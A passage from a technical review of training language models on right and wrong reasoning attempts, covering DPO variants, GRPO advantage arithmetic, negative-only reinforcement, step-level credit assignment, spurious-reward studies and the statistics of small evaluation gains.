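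The recipe may need changes for a different kind of model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reused the Olmo 3 pairs on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. DPO lowered the model's accuracy until the developers switched off the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the sub-networks. The same recipe didn't lower accuracy in an ordinary model.

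### How much correctness matters

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether each pair of reasoning chains needs one correct and one incorrect answer. They sampled chains from one model, Nemotron-4B, for 3,500 maths problems. For the same problems, they built four sets of pairs, covering every combination of correct and incorrect answers for the preferred and rejected chains. They then trained Nemotron-8B on each set with DPO. Its maths score was about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. The gain was largest when the preferred chain was correct and the rejected one incorrect, and smallest when both were incorrect. The score rose even when the preferred chain was incorrect and the rejected one correct.

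Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But if this model's correct chains are better reasoned on average, reversing the pairs reverses the difference in quality, so it can't explain a gain in both directions. Something common to all four sets, such as the format or length of the chains, may explain part of the gain, and differences this small could also be due to chance. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by contrast, training a model to prefer the responses of a smaller model from the same family to its own lowered its average score from 63.9 to 63.2.

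When Lee and colleagues kept the rejected chains the same and took the preferred ones from stronger models, maths scores barely changed, but science and coding scores improved steadily. They also had a language model rate the chains, and selected the pairs with the widest gaps between ratings. Training on as few as 5,000 of these pairs worked as well as training on all 16,500, or better. Selection worked best when the chains were rated on how well each step followed from the one before.

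### Giving the flawed chain less weight

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, use the wrong attempts that developers normally discard when they collect chains from a strong teacher. Their teacher was DeepSeek-R1, and the student was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The student first imitated 78,000 correct chains. It then trained on 53,000 pairs with a loss named REDI:

$$L = -\frac{\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|} + \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi(y^- \mid x)}{|y^-|}.$$

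With $\alpha = 0$, the model only learns to imitate the correct chain, and with $\alpha = 1$, the two chains count equally. The researchers chose $\alpha = 0.8$. The loss then equals 0.8 times the equal-weight loss plus 0.2 times the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so REDI includes a likelihood term like the one Pang and colleagues add to DPO.

Xu and colleagues left the reference model and the factor that fades as the margin grows out of REDI because of what they saw with DPO. At $\beta = 0.001$, DPO's accuracy on 500 competition problems peaked at about 80.9%, then collapsed as the probabilities of both kinds of chain fell sharply. At $\beta = 0.1$, training was stable but accuracy peaked at 78.3%. Training with REDI's loss also collapsed when the weights were equal and the learning rate was high, but setting $\alpha = 0.8$ prevented this at the same learning rate.

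The table shows average accuracy over five maths tests. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for length and has no reference model.

| Passes of imitation | Training on pairs | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 41.9 |
| 3 | DPO | 47.2 |
| 3 | SimPO | 47.2 |
| 3 | Equal weights | 47.7 |
| 3 | REDI | 48.3 |
| 5 | None | 45.8 |
| 5 | REDI | 49.5 |

REDI adds 3.7 points after five passes of imitation, when imitation had stopped improving the model. This is a fairer measure than the 6.4-point gain after three passes, because two more passes of imitation add 3.9 points without any flawed chains. REDI scores only 1.1 points higher than DPO, and Xu and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each run, which favours all the methods trained on pairs.

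### Near misses and similar pairs

A model should learn the most from near misses, but a correct chain and its near miss may also be similar inside the model, and such pairs are the most likely to cause displacement. Chains with similar wording needn't be similar inside the model, though. The two ticket chains look alike but mean different things, whereas "No" and "Never" have nearly the same meaning despite looking different. Razin and colleagues studied chat and refusals, so their results don't show how risky near misses are in maths.

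Recent work mostly tries to keep the informative pairs and change how the model learns from them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* argues against discarding difficult pairs and introduces them through a curriculum, which beat both plain DPO and DPO with a likelihood term in its tests. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* trains on small-margin pairs with a separate method. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the penalty from which DPO is derived, so that training no longer rewards driving both probabilities toward zero.

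It is unclear how much these refinements help in practice. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 variants beat plain DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. It also cites a finding by Pollanen that, as $\beta$ varied, larger margins correlated with worse reasoning (−0.91) for a LLaMA model on logic tasks. The margin is therefore a poor guide to progress, whichever loss a developer chooses. Developers can detect displacement during training by tracking the log-probability of the correct chains, and can check whether it does any harm by measuring accuracy on new problems.

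## Reinforcement learning from right and wrong attempts

DPO usually trains on pairs collected in advance. As the policy improves, it stops making some of the mistakes in those pairs and starts making others that the pairs don't include. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the current policy generates both the right and the wrong attempts, and a program marks them. Each update makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, and the updated policy then generates the next attempts.

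### From marks to advantages

A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. Lambert describes it as a relative of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward the policy will get, and it reinforces whatever earns more than predicted. GRPO saves memory by dropping that network and comparing each attempt with the others in its group. It uses the same formula as RECAP, in which an attempt's advantage $A$ is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The reward here is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one.

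Suppose two of eight attempts at the ticket question are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right attempt gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The two right attempts together get +3.46 and the six wrong ones −3.46, so the values for the group sum to zero.

| Right attempts out of 8 | Each right attempt | Each wrong attempt |
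|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value. When all eight attempts are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. This wastes a lot of computing power. In *RL Starts before RL* (2026), only about 54% of groups of eight contained both right and wrong answers.

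Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the attempt. GRPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\bigr)$$

over the tokens, often minus a KL penalty. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the upward push on a token in a right attempt stops once the token is 20% more probable than it was, and the downward push on a token in a wrong attempt stops once it is 20% less probable.

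### Twelve pairs in one group

GRPO never forms pairs explicitly, but its update contains them. Write $g^+$ for the average direction that makes the right attempts more probable, and $g^-$ for the same average over the wrong ones. Before any clipping, the update for the ticket group is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\bigl(2 \times 1.73\, g^+ - 6 \times 0.58\, g^-\bigr) = 0.43\,(g^+ - g^-).$$

This is 0.43 times the average difference over all 2 × 6 = 12 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt. In general the factor is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of right attempts, so questions that the policy gets right half the time have the most influence. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) writes the whole GRPO objective as a sum over such pairs, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes it as a weighted contrastive loss on samples from the previous policy. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*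 (2026) proves that, without clipping, the gradients of GRPO and DPO consist of the same pairwise differences with different positive weights.

Two papers disagree about whether GRPO is equivalent to DPO, but both of their claims hold because one concerns the direction of the update and the other its size. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO is in effect DPO on fresh data. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves that neither can be rewritten as the other, because the weight GRPO gives a pair depends on the rest of the group. In a group of eight, the gap between the advantages of a right and a wrong ticket chain is 2.0 if four chains are right, 2.3 if two are, and 3.0 if one is. In DPO, the weight of a pair depends only on the probabilities of its own two chains. This matters in practice because DPO keeps increasing a pair's margin until it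 is large, while GRPO stops learning from a question once the whole group gets it right.

If the model learns from the contrast between right and wrong attempts, two attempts per question should be enough. When one is right and the other wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1. When both are right or both are wrong, the advantages are zero. Over many updates, the average advantages still reflect how hard the question is. At a success rate of 25%, a right attempt is paired with a wrong one 75% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.75, while a wrong attempt's is −0.25. Their sizes have a ratio of three to one, the same as the advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 in a larger group where 25% of attempts are right.

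Wu and colleagues compared groups of two attempts with groups of sixteen on maths problems. The smaller groups needed an eighth of the attempts and 21% of the training time, and the resulting models kept 98.1% of the average performance. That percentage slightly overstates how much of the gain from training they kept, because it includes what the models could do before training. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on the MATH problems rose from 65.1% to 74.4% on 500 of the test problems with groups of two and to 76.0% with groups of sixteen, so the smaller groups produced 85% of the gain. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they produced 98% of it.

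### Training on wrong attempts only

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight attempts per problem. One run used only the right attempts, each with a reward of +1, and another used only the wrong ones, each with a reward of −1. They switched off the normalization in these runs because it would have turned identical rewards into zeros.

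Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled attempts are right, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of eight attempts are right, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 46%. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@256 in percent. For the last row, Zhu and colleagues used both right and wrong attempts but gave the right ones a tenth of the weight.

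| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC 2023, 1 try | AMC 2023, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both, GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
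| Both, right ones at a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On MATH, the model trained only on its wrong attempts gained 12.5 points with one try, compared with 13.1 for GRPO. With 256 tries, it did no worse than the untrained model. Training only on right attempts gained 10.9 points with one try, but with four or more tries the model did worse than before training. The AIME results agree but are much weaker evidence, since 53.3% and 46.7% are 16 and 14 of only 30 problems.

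A second model, Qwen3-4B, can either reason at length or answer more directly. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode. Its long-reasoning mode already solved 94.5% of the MATH problems in one try, so the model was already able to solve most of them. Training on wrong attempts brought the direct mode to 94.0% and GRPO brought it to 93.9%, while training on right attempts didn't improve it.

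The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the PPO and GRPO runs included a small KL penalty and the one-sided runs didn't. Nearly all the evidence also comes from Qwen models, some of which improve in maths even when the rewards are random. A correct solution can also be marked wrong because the program can't read its format, so some of what the model learned from its wrong attempts may have been how to present an answer.

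### Where the lost probability goes

It may seem odd that a model can improve without reinforcing anything correct. The explanation lies in how an update moves probability between tokens. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the probabilities follow from the scores. Zhu and colleagues derive what happens when the policy has written token $y$ in a wrong attempt. If $\pi_v$ is the probability of token $v$, the scores change in proportion to

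$$\Delta z_y = -(1 - \pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = \pi_v \;\text{ for every other token } v.$$

Suppose the policy has written "40 × 1.25 = 50. Then 50 −" and continues with 10, which leads to the wrong answer 40. Treating each number as one token and exaggerating the size of the step, we get:

| Next number | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | −0.50 | 30% |
| 12.5 | 40% | +0.40 | 59% |
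| 25 | 9% | +0.09 | 10% |
| 7 | 1% | +0.01 | 1% |

The update contains no information about which number is right, but 12.5 is now the most likely answer because the policy already gave it the highest probability among the alternatives. If 25 had started at 40% and 12.5 at 9%, the same update would have made 25 the most likely answer. The policy would then have to write 25, be marked wrong, and have the probability of 25 lowered too before 12.5 could become the most likely.

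Tokens to which the policy gives a very high probability barely change. An equals sign with a probability of 99% gets a change of −0.01, so a wrong attempt does little damage to basic grammar and notation. The updates also stop once the policy no longer makes the mistake.

Training on a right attempt makes the alternatives less likely, including the good ones. After "Then 50", both "× 0.75" and "− 12.5" lead to 37.5. Suppose the multiplication sign has a probability of 50%, the minus sign 40% and a division sign 10%. When the policy multiplies and gets the right answer, an update of the same size raises multiplication to 70% and cuts subtraction to 23%. Multiplication then appears in more of the next attempts and gets reinforced more often. Zhu and colleagues tracked the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. Entropy stayed near its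 original level when the model trained only on wrong attempts and fell quickly when it trained only on right ones. PPO and GRPO were in between.

Nothing in the RLVR objective prevents this narrowing. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the objective does not depend on how probability is divided among correct answers. A policy that always multiplies and a policy that sometimes subtracts get the same reward if they are right equally often.

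They also get the same pass@k, so pass@k is an imperfect measure of variety, as Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. In their experiments, correct solutions from the model trained with GRPO were 15% less varied in wording than those from the comparison model. On GSM8K, neither model was consistently ahead at pass@8 or pass@32.

Success over many tries falls when the narrowing affects problems that the policy seldom solves. For example, a policy that solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 2% has an average success rate of 26% with one try and over 99% with 256. If training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%, the average becomes 45% with one try but only 61% with 256. The policy is then more useful to someone who asks once but less useful to someone who can check hundreds of answers.

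*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports this pattern for Qwen3-14B, where reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that such training sharpens a model without expanding what it can do. The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion, because 66.7% and 63.3% would be 20 and 19 problems on a test of 30. The MATH results above are better evidence, and they suggest that the loss comes mainly from reinforcing right attempts.

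### Blame for valid steps

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, when only the final answer earns a reward, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame. It therefore doesn't identify the mistake in a wrong attempt. In the flawed ticket chain, each token in the valid step "40 × 1.25 = 50" gets −0.58, the same as each token in the mistaken step "50 − 10 = 40".

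The other attempts in the group can correct this. If all eight attempts begin with the valid step "40 × 1.25 = 50", the two right ones push it up by a total of 3.46 and the six wrong ones push it down by the same amount, so the effects cancel. But if the two right attempts begin by multiplying 1.25 by 0.75 instead, only the wrong attempts contain "40 × 1.25 = 50", and the policy learns to avoid a valid step.

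Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how penalizing wrong attempts affects the probability of right ones in three small models. They made a single GRPO update on one question at a time and checked how much more probable the right attempts had become. The increase was often tiny, and for some questions the right attempts became less probable, much like the likelihood displacement in DPO. When the researchers removed the penalties on wrong attempts, many of the increases were several times larger.

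The wrong attempts on the affected questions tended to be nearly right. For example, one question asks how many of the primes below 30 are odd. The wrong attempt lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and answers 8 instead of 9. The tokens that did the most harm when penalized included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which a correct solution also needs.

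Their remedy, NTHR, compares the model's internal vectors for each token of a wrong attempt with those for the right attempts, and reduces the penalty on tokens whose vectors are too similar. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five maths tests.

| Model | Before | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
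| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The gains from NTHR are consistent but fragile. The largest, on the 3B model, comes entirely from the AMC competition, where the score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. Excluding AMC, the average is 33.5% with NTHR and 33.6% without it. Deng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without penalties, and it scored 39.8%. The penalties therefore seem to have improved the model slightly, even though they held back the right attempts.

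A more direct approach is to find the first mistake. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, use a second language model as a teacher. The teacher solves the question, and a program checks its answer. If the teacher's answer is right, it marks the first wrong step in each of the policy's wrong attempts, using its own solution as a reference. If the teacher's answer is wrong, the group of attempts gets ordinary GRPO advantages.

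In the version they recommend, tokens before the first mistake start from an advantage of zero, and all other tokens keep their GRPO advantage. The method then subtracts the average over all tokens in the group. Take the ticket group with two right chains and six copies of "40 × 1.25 = 50. Then 50 − 10 = 40. The ticket costs 40." Each chain has 15 words and symbols, and the first five of each wrong chain are valid. The average is 0.14, so the advantages become:

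| Part of the group | GRPO | Cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Right chains | +1.73 | +1.59 |
| Valid first step of a wrong chain | −0.58 | −0.14 |
| The rest of a wrong chain | −0.58 | −0.72 |

The abstract describes the advantage of the valid part as positive, but with this setting it can be slightly negative, as it is here. Rewarding the valid part more would push the policy toward long, safe openings.

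The method depends on how well the teacher can locate mistakes. Han and colleagues tested this on 50 right attempts and 50 wrong ones in which people had marked the first mistake. Given a correct solution, three teachers judged 91 to 93% of the attempts correctly. The strongest teacher placed the mistake within one sentence of the human mark 80% of the time, while Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B did so 57% and 52% of the time. Given a wrong solution, these two could barely tell right attempts from wrong ones, so checking the teacher's answer first is essential.

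Cliff did 7% better than GRPO over twelve combinations of policy, teacher and subject. It also beat a version in which the teacher only judged whole attempts, so even this rough localization contributed to the gain, beyond the effect of adding a teacher.

Other methods locate the mistake without a general-purpose teacher. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes VPPO, which uses a step-level reward model to find the first error and rewards the steps before it. The paper's own method looks for changes in the policy's intermediate answers, so it needs no other model. It can also penalize detours in right attempts. However, penalizing a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning a less reliable account of how the model reaches its answers.

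### How hard to push down

The push on a right token fades as its probability approaches 100%, but the push on a wrong token, $1 - \pi_y$, grows as the token becomes rarer, so the formula sets no probability at which the push stops. Clipping limits the change in each round, and the policy seldom writes rare tokens, but small harmful changes can still add up. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong attempts alone. It didn't decline when they included the right attempts at a tenth of the weight, so a little reinforcement seems to be enough to keep training stable.

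GRPO's own weights can also be risky, because the strongest penalties fall where the labels are least reliable. When seven of eight attempts are marked right, the remaining one gets −2.65 on every token, the largest penalty in the table. But for a policy that is right 98% of the time, about a third of the rejected attempts can be correct, as calculated earlier. With groups of two, no penalty exceeds 1.

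Several papers from 2026 change the size of the penalties:

- *ResRL* (2026) warns that simply giving wrong attempts more weight also penalizes what they have in common with right ones. It suppresses only the part of a wrong attempt's internal representation that the right attempts don't share.
- *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training helps more on problems where the wrong answers in a group vary. If every wrong ticket attempt ends in 40, its method adds to the penalty. If they end in 40, 30 and 25, it shifts the penalties between them according to how surprising each error is.
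- *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) changes GRPO's balance between right and wrong attempts. On one benchmark, this raised success with 256 tries from 92.5% to 97.5%.

### When every attempt fails

None of these changes helps the policy learn a method it never tries. If it always treats equal percentages as cancelling, all eight answers are 40 and GRPO has nothing to compare. A fixed penalty of −1 would at least push the policy away from 40, but the probability would go to its next most likely answer, which could be 30 or 25. The correct method would gain almost no probability if it started close to zero.

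Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectRL*, train a policy using wrong attempts by a stronger model. They collected 69,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 that a checking program had marked as incorrect. During training, some of the policy's prompts include one of these solutions, with a warning that it may contain subtle mistakes and an instruction to learn from it, avoid its errors and find the correct answer. At first, four of the eight attempts at each question use such a prompt. The number falls to two by step 150 and to none by step 250, so the policy ends up working without these solutions, as it must in use.

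Including a failed solution in the prompt makes a group more likely to contain both right and wrong attempts. If the policy solves a question 2% of the time, eight unaided attempts have only a 15% chance of including a right one. If four of the eight attempts see the failed solution and their success rate rises to 20%, the chance rises to 62%. The update then reinforces the right answer in the prompt that contains the failed solution, so the benefit has to carry over to the question alone.

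Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.0% on six maths tests with GRPO and 42.4% with ReflectRL. More than half of that gain comes from one test, Minerva, where the score rose from 19.1% to 37.5%. The average gain on the other five was 2.9 points. Outside maths, the average rose from 20.9% with GRPO to 40.0% with ReflectRL, mostly because the score on the ARC science questions rose from 22.5% to 65.4%. Guessing among four options would score more than 22.5%, so the model trained with GRPO probably often answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. If so, the gain is weaker evidence of general reasoning ability than Bi and colleagues take it to be. Smaller Qwen models made modest gains in maths, from 20.5% to 21.8% for the 1.5B model and from 27.2% to 28.8% for the 3B.

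These results seem to contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that a wrong draft in the prompt usually lowers accuracy. The source of the draft may explain the difference. In Bi and colleagues' tests, the policy's own failures helped only a little, while a weaker model's failures and DeepSeek-R1's failures on other questions did harm. A step-level reward model rated DeepSeek-R1's failed solutions as sound for longer before they went wrong. They may therefore give a small model a good start that it couldn't have produced itself. Removing either the valid opening or the part with the error reduced the benefit. Showing the policy only the wrong final answer was worse than giving it no help.

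Some of the 69,000 solutions marked as failures may be correct. One of the printed examples asks which number gives a quotient of 10 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 20. DeepSeek-R1 could very likely work out 210, so a faulty key or an unreadable answer is the likelier reason it was marked wrong. If many of the solutions are correct, the policy is partly learning from good demonstrations. The poor result with final answers alone is some evidence against this, since correct answers should have helped. Checking a sample by hand would show roughly how many of the failures are real.

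## Testing whether the contrast caused the gain, and choosing a method

The failed solutions in Bi and colleagues' study may have helped because they contained mistakes or because they started well. Most methods in the earlier sections leave similar doubt about what caused the gain. Adding flawed chains to a prompt or training set also adds text, changes the format and often lengthens training, and any of these can raise a score.

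### Controls for the contrast

Suppose a developer adds near misses to a set of correct chains about percentages, and accuracy on new problems rises. The developer can separate the possible causes with four more runs.

| Control | If it does as well as the contrast | If it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Correct examples only, with the same total number of tokens | Extra material explains the gain | Flawed chains add something that more correct ones don't |
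| The same chains, with random labels or none | The model isn't using the labels | Knowing which chain is wrong matters |
| Nonsense labelled as wrong, in place of near misses | The headings or the format explain the gain | The content of the mistakes matters |
| Correct-only training with the same computing power | Longer training explains the gain | The contrast is worth its cost |

Alazraki and colleagues' prompt with fourteen correct examples controls for length. Few of the training studies include a comparable control, though one can change the conclusion. In Xu and colleagues' study, for example, two more passes of imitation produced more than half of the gain that had seemed to come from training on pairs. A fair count of computing power includes generating and checking the flawed chains and running any reference model.

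If a prompt labels reasoning chains "wrong" at random, half the headings are false and may mislead the model. A developer therefore also needs to test the prompt without headings. Random labels are a cleaner control in DPO. They mark the correct chain as preferred in half the pairs and the flawed chain in the other half, so the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where the model starts. If accuracy still rises, something other than the labels caused it.

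Testing the model outside the training subject can help show what it learned from the pairs. If training on pairs about percentages also improves its answers about probability, the model may have learned to check its steps. But it may only have learned to write its answers in the expected form, so the gain doesn't prove that its reasoning improved. If it improves only on percentage problems, it may have learned about those particular mistakes, which may be enough for the developer's purpose.

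### The uncertainty of a small gain

When Chen and colleagues reran contrastive prompting in 2026, GPT-4o-mini's score on GSM8K rose from 90.9% to 92.4%. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems. If we treat the two scores as coming from independent samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.909 \times 0.091 + 0.924 \times 0.076}{1319}} = 0.0108.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 2.1 points, so the interval runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.6. A researcher would need about 5,300 problems in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.5 points.

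The samples aren't really independent, because both prompts face the same problems. Easy problems are easy for both, and they reveal nothing about which prompt is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends testing the differences question by question. Let $b$ be the number of problems that only the contrastive prompt solves and $c$ the number that only the ordinary prompt solves. With $n$ problems in total, the standard error becomes

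$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The scores correspond to about 120 and 100 wrong answers, so $b - c$ is about 20. The margin depends on how much the two sets of wrong answers overlap, which the scores alone don't show.

| Both wrong | Only contrastive right | Only ordinary right | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 111 | 91 | −0.6 to 3.6 |
| 30 | 90 | 70 | −0.4 to 3.4 |
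| 80 | 40 | 20 | 0.4 to 2.7 |

The first row shows what we would expect if the two prompts' results were independent. In the last row, the prompts disagree on only 60 problems. If they were equally good, a split as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen about 1% of the time. The same 1.5-point difference can therefore be noise or a fairly convincing gain, and readers can tell which only if the researchers publish the results for every problem.

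Averaging several attempts per question also reduces the noise from a model's varying answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 problems, where averaging lowers the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

Published margins of error may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking weren't statistically significant.

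### Contests with 30 problems

Many studies of reasoning report results on the AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024 and two other maths tests, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 points, and scores varied most on the contests with few problems. Running one model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

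One of DeepSeek's small reasoning models averaged 28.7% on the contest over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If two equally good models both vary this much, their scores on one run each will differ by up to 13 points, or four problems, 95% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces this margin to about 4 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

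More runs give a more precise score on these 30 problems, but don't make the problems more representative of competition maths. Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning. LIMR scored higher than the original model on AIME 2024 (30.7% against 20.7%) but slightly lower on AIME 2025 (7.8% against 8.7%). They found the same pattern in other models trained by reinforcement learning, and attribute it to overfitting.

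Training the same model again with a different seed can produce different results, so a comparison of two training methods needs several training runs of each. Repeating the test on a single trained model doesn't measure this variation.

### Random rewards

In RLVR, the control for labels is to reward attempts at random. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A coin toss decided whether each attempt earned a reward, so an answer of 40 to the ticket question would have been as likely to be rewarded as 37.5. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones.

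They also rewarded only attempts that matched a wrong answer the model itself often gave, which added 24.1 points. Rewarding any attempt that put something in the answer box added 13.8 points. Most other model families gained little from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, or got worse. OLMo2-7B, for instance, improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping. Without clipping, random rewards should teach the model nothing, because they are as likely to push each attempt up as down. Suppose a token has a probability of 85%. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping stops the upward push at 1.2 × 85% = 102%, which the token can never reach, and the downward push at 0.8 × 85% = 68%. On average, the token gains probability, so the model does more of what it already tended to do.

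Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It couldn't run the code, so it also wrote the output it predicted. For example, it might write `print(40 * 1.25 * 0.75)` followed by 37.5. The answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

But much of the improvement doesn't require any training. The next table compares the same model's scores on MATH-500. The standardized measurement comes from Hochlehnert and colleagues. The result with irrelevant text comes from *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's group, and the result with one solved example comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). The other scores are from Shao and colleagues.

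| Change to the model or the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None, default prompt | 49.4 |
| None, standardized measurement | 64.3 |
| Answer must begin "Let's solve this using Python." | 64.4 |
| Irrelevant text in the prompt | about 69 |
| One solved example in the prompt | 75.4 |
| Training with random rewards | 70.8 |
| Training with rewards for wrong answers | 73.5 |
| Training with correct rewards | 78.5 |

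About 15 of the 21 points gained from random rewards disappear if we use the standardized score as the baseline. In an essay from May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in most of the seven papers they examined, including *Spurious Rewards*. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the original model did when measured properly.

### Test problems seen in pretraining

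Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation, that the model had already seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

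They then trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards made the model collapse. This is good evidence that random rewards can't replace correct ones on new problems, but it doesn't prove that memory caused the gain on MATH-500, because the new task also differs in kind and difficulty. The "correct" reward differed too, because it gave partial credit for answers close to the right number.

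Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside the network. After training with spurious rewards, the model predicted the answers to MATH-500 problems better but the text of the problems worse. The researchers located the retrieval of these answers in a few middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling individual units there. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which also includes any question where the model only learned to present its answer properly.

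### Later replies

Memory can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems to test two versions of OLMo-2 7B, saved at neighbouring points in its pretraining. They trained both on identical attempts with identical random rewards. Over 16 runs, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. Since the data were the same, the difference must come from what each version could already do.

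They also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised a later version's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The best of 32 exaggerates the typical effect, and the instruction also specified how to write the answer. Even so, nonsense can be a misleading control, because the text around it can produce much of the gain.

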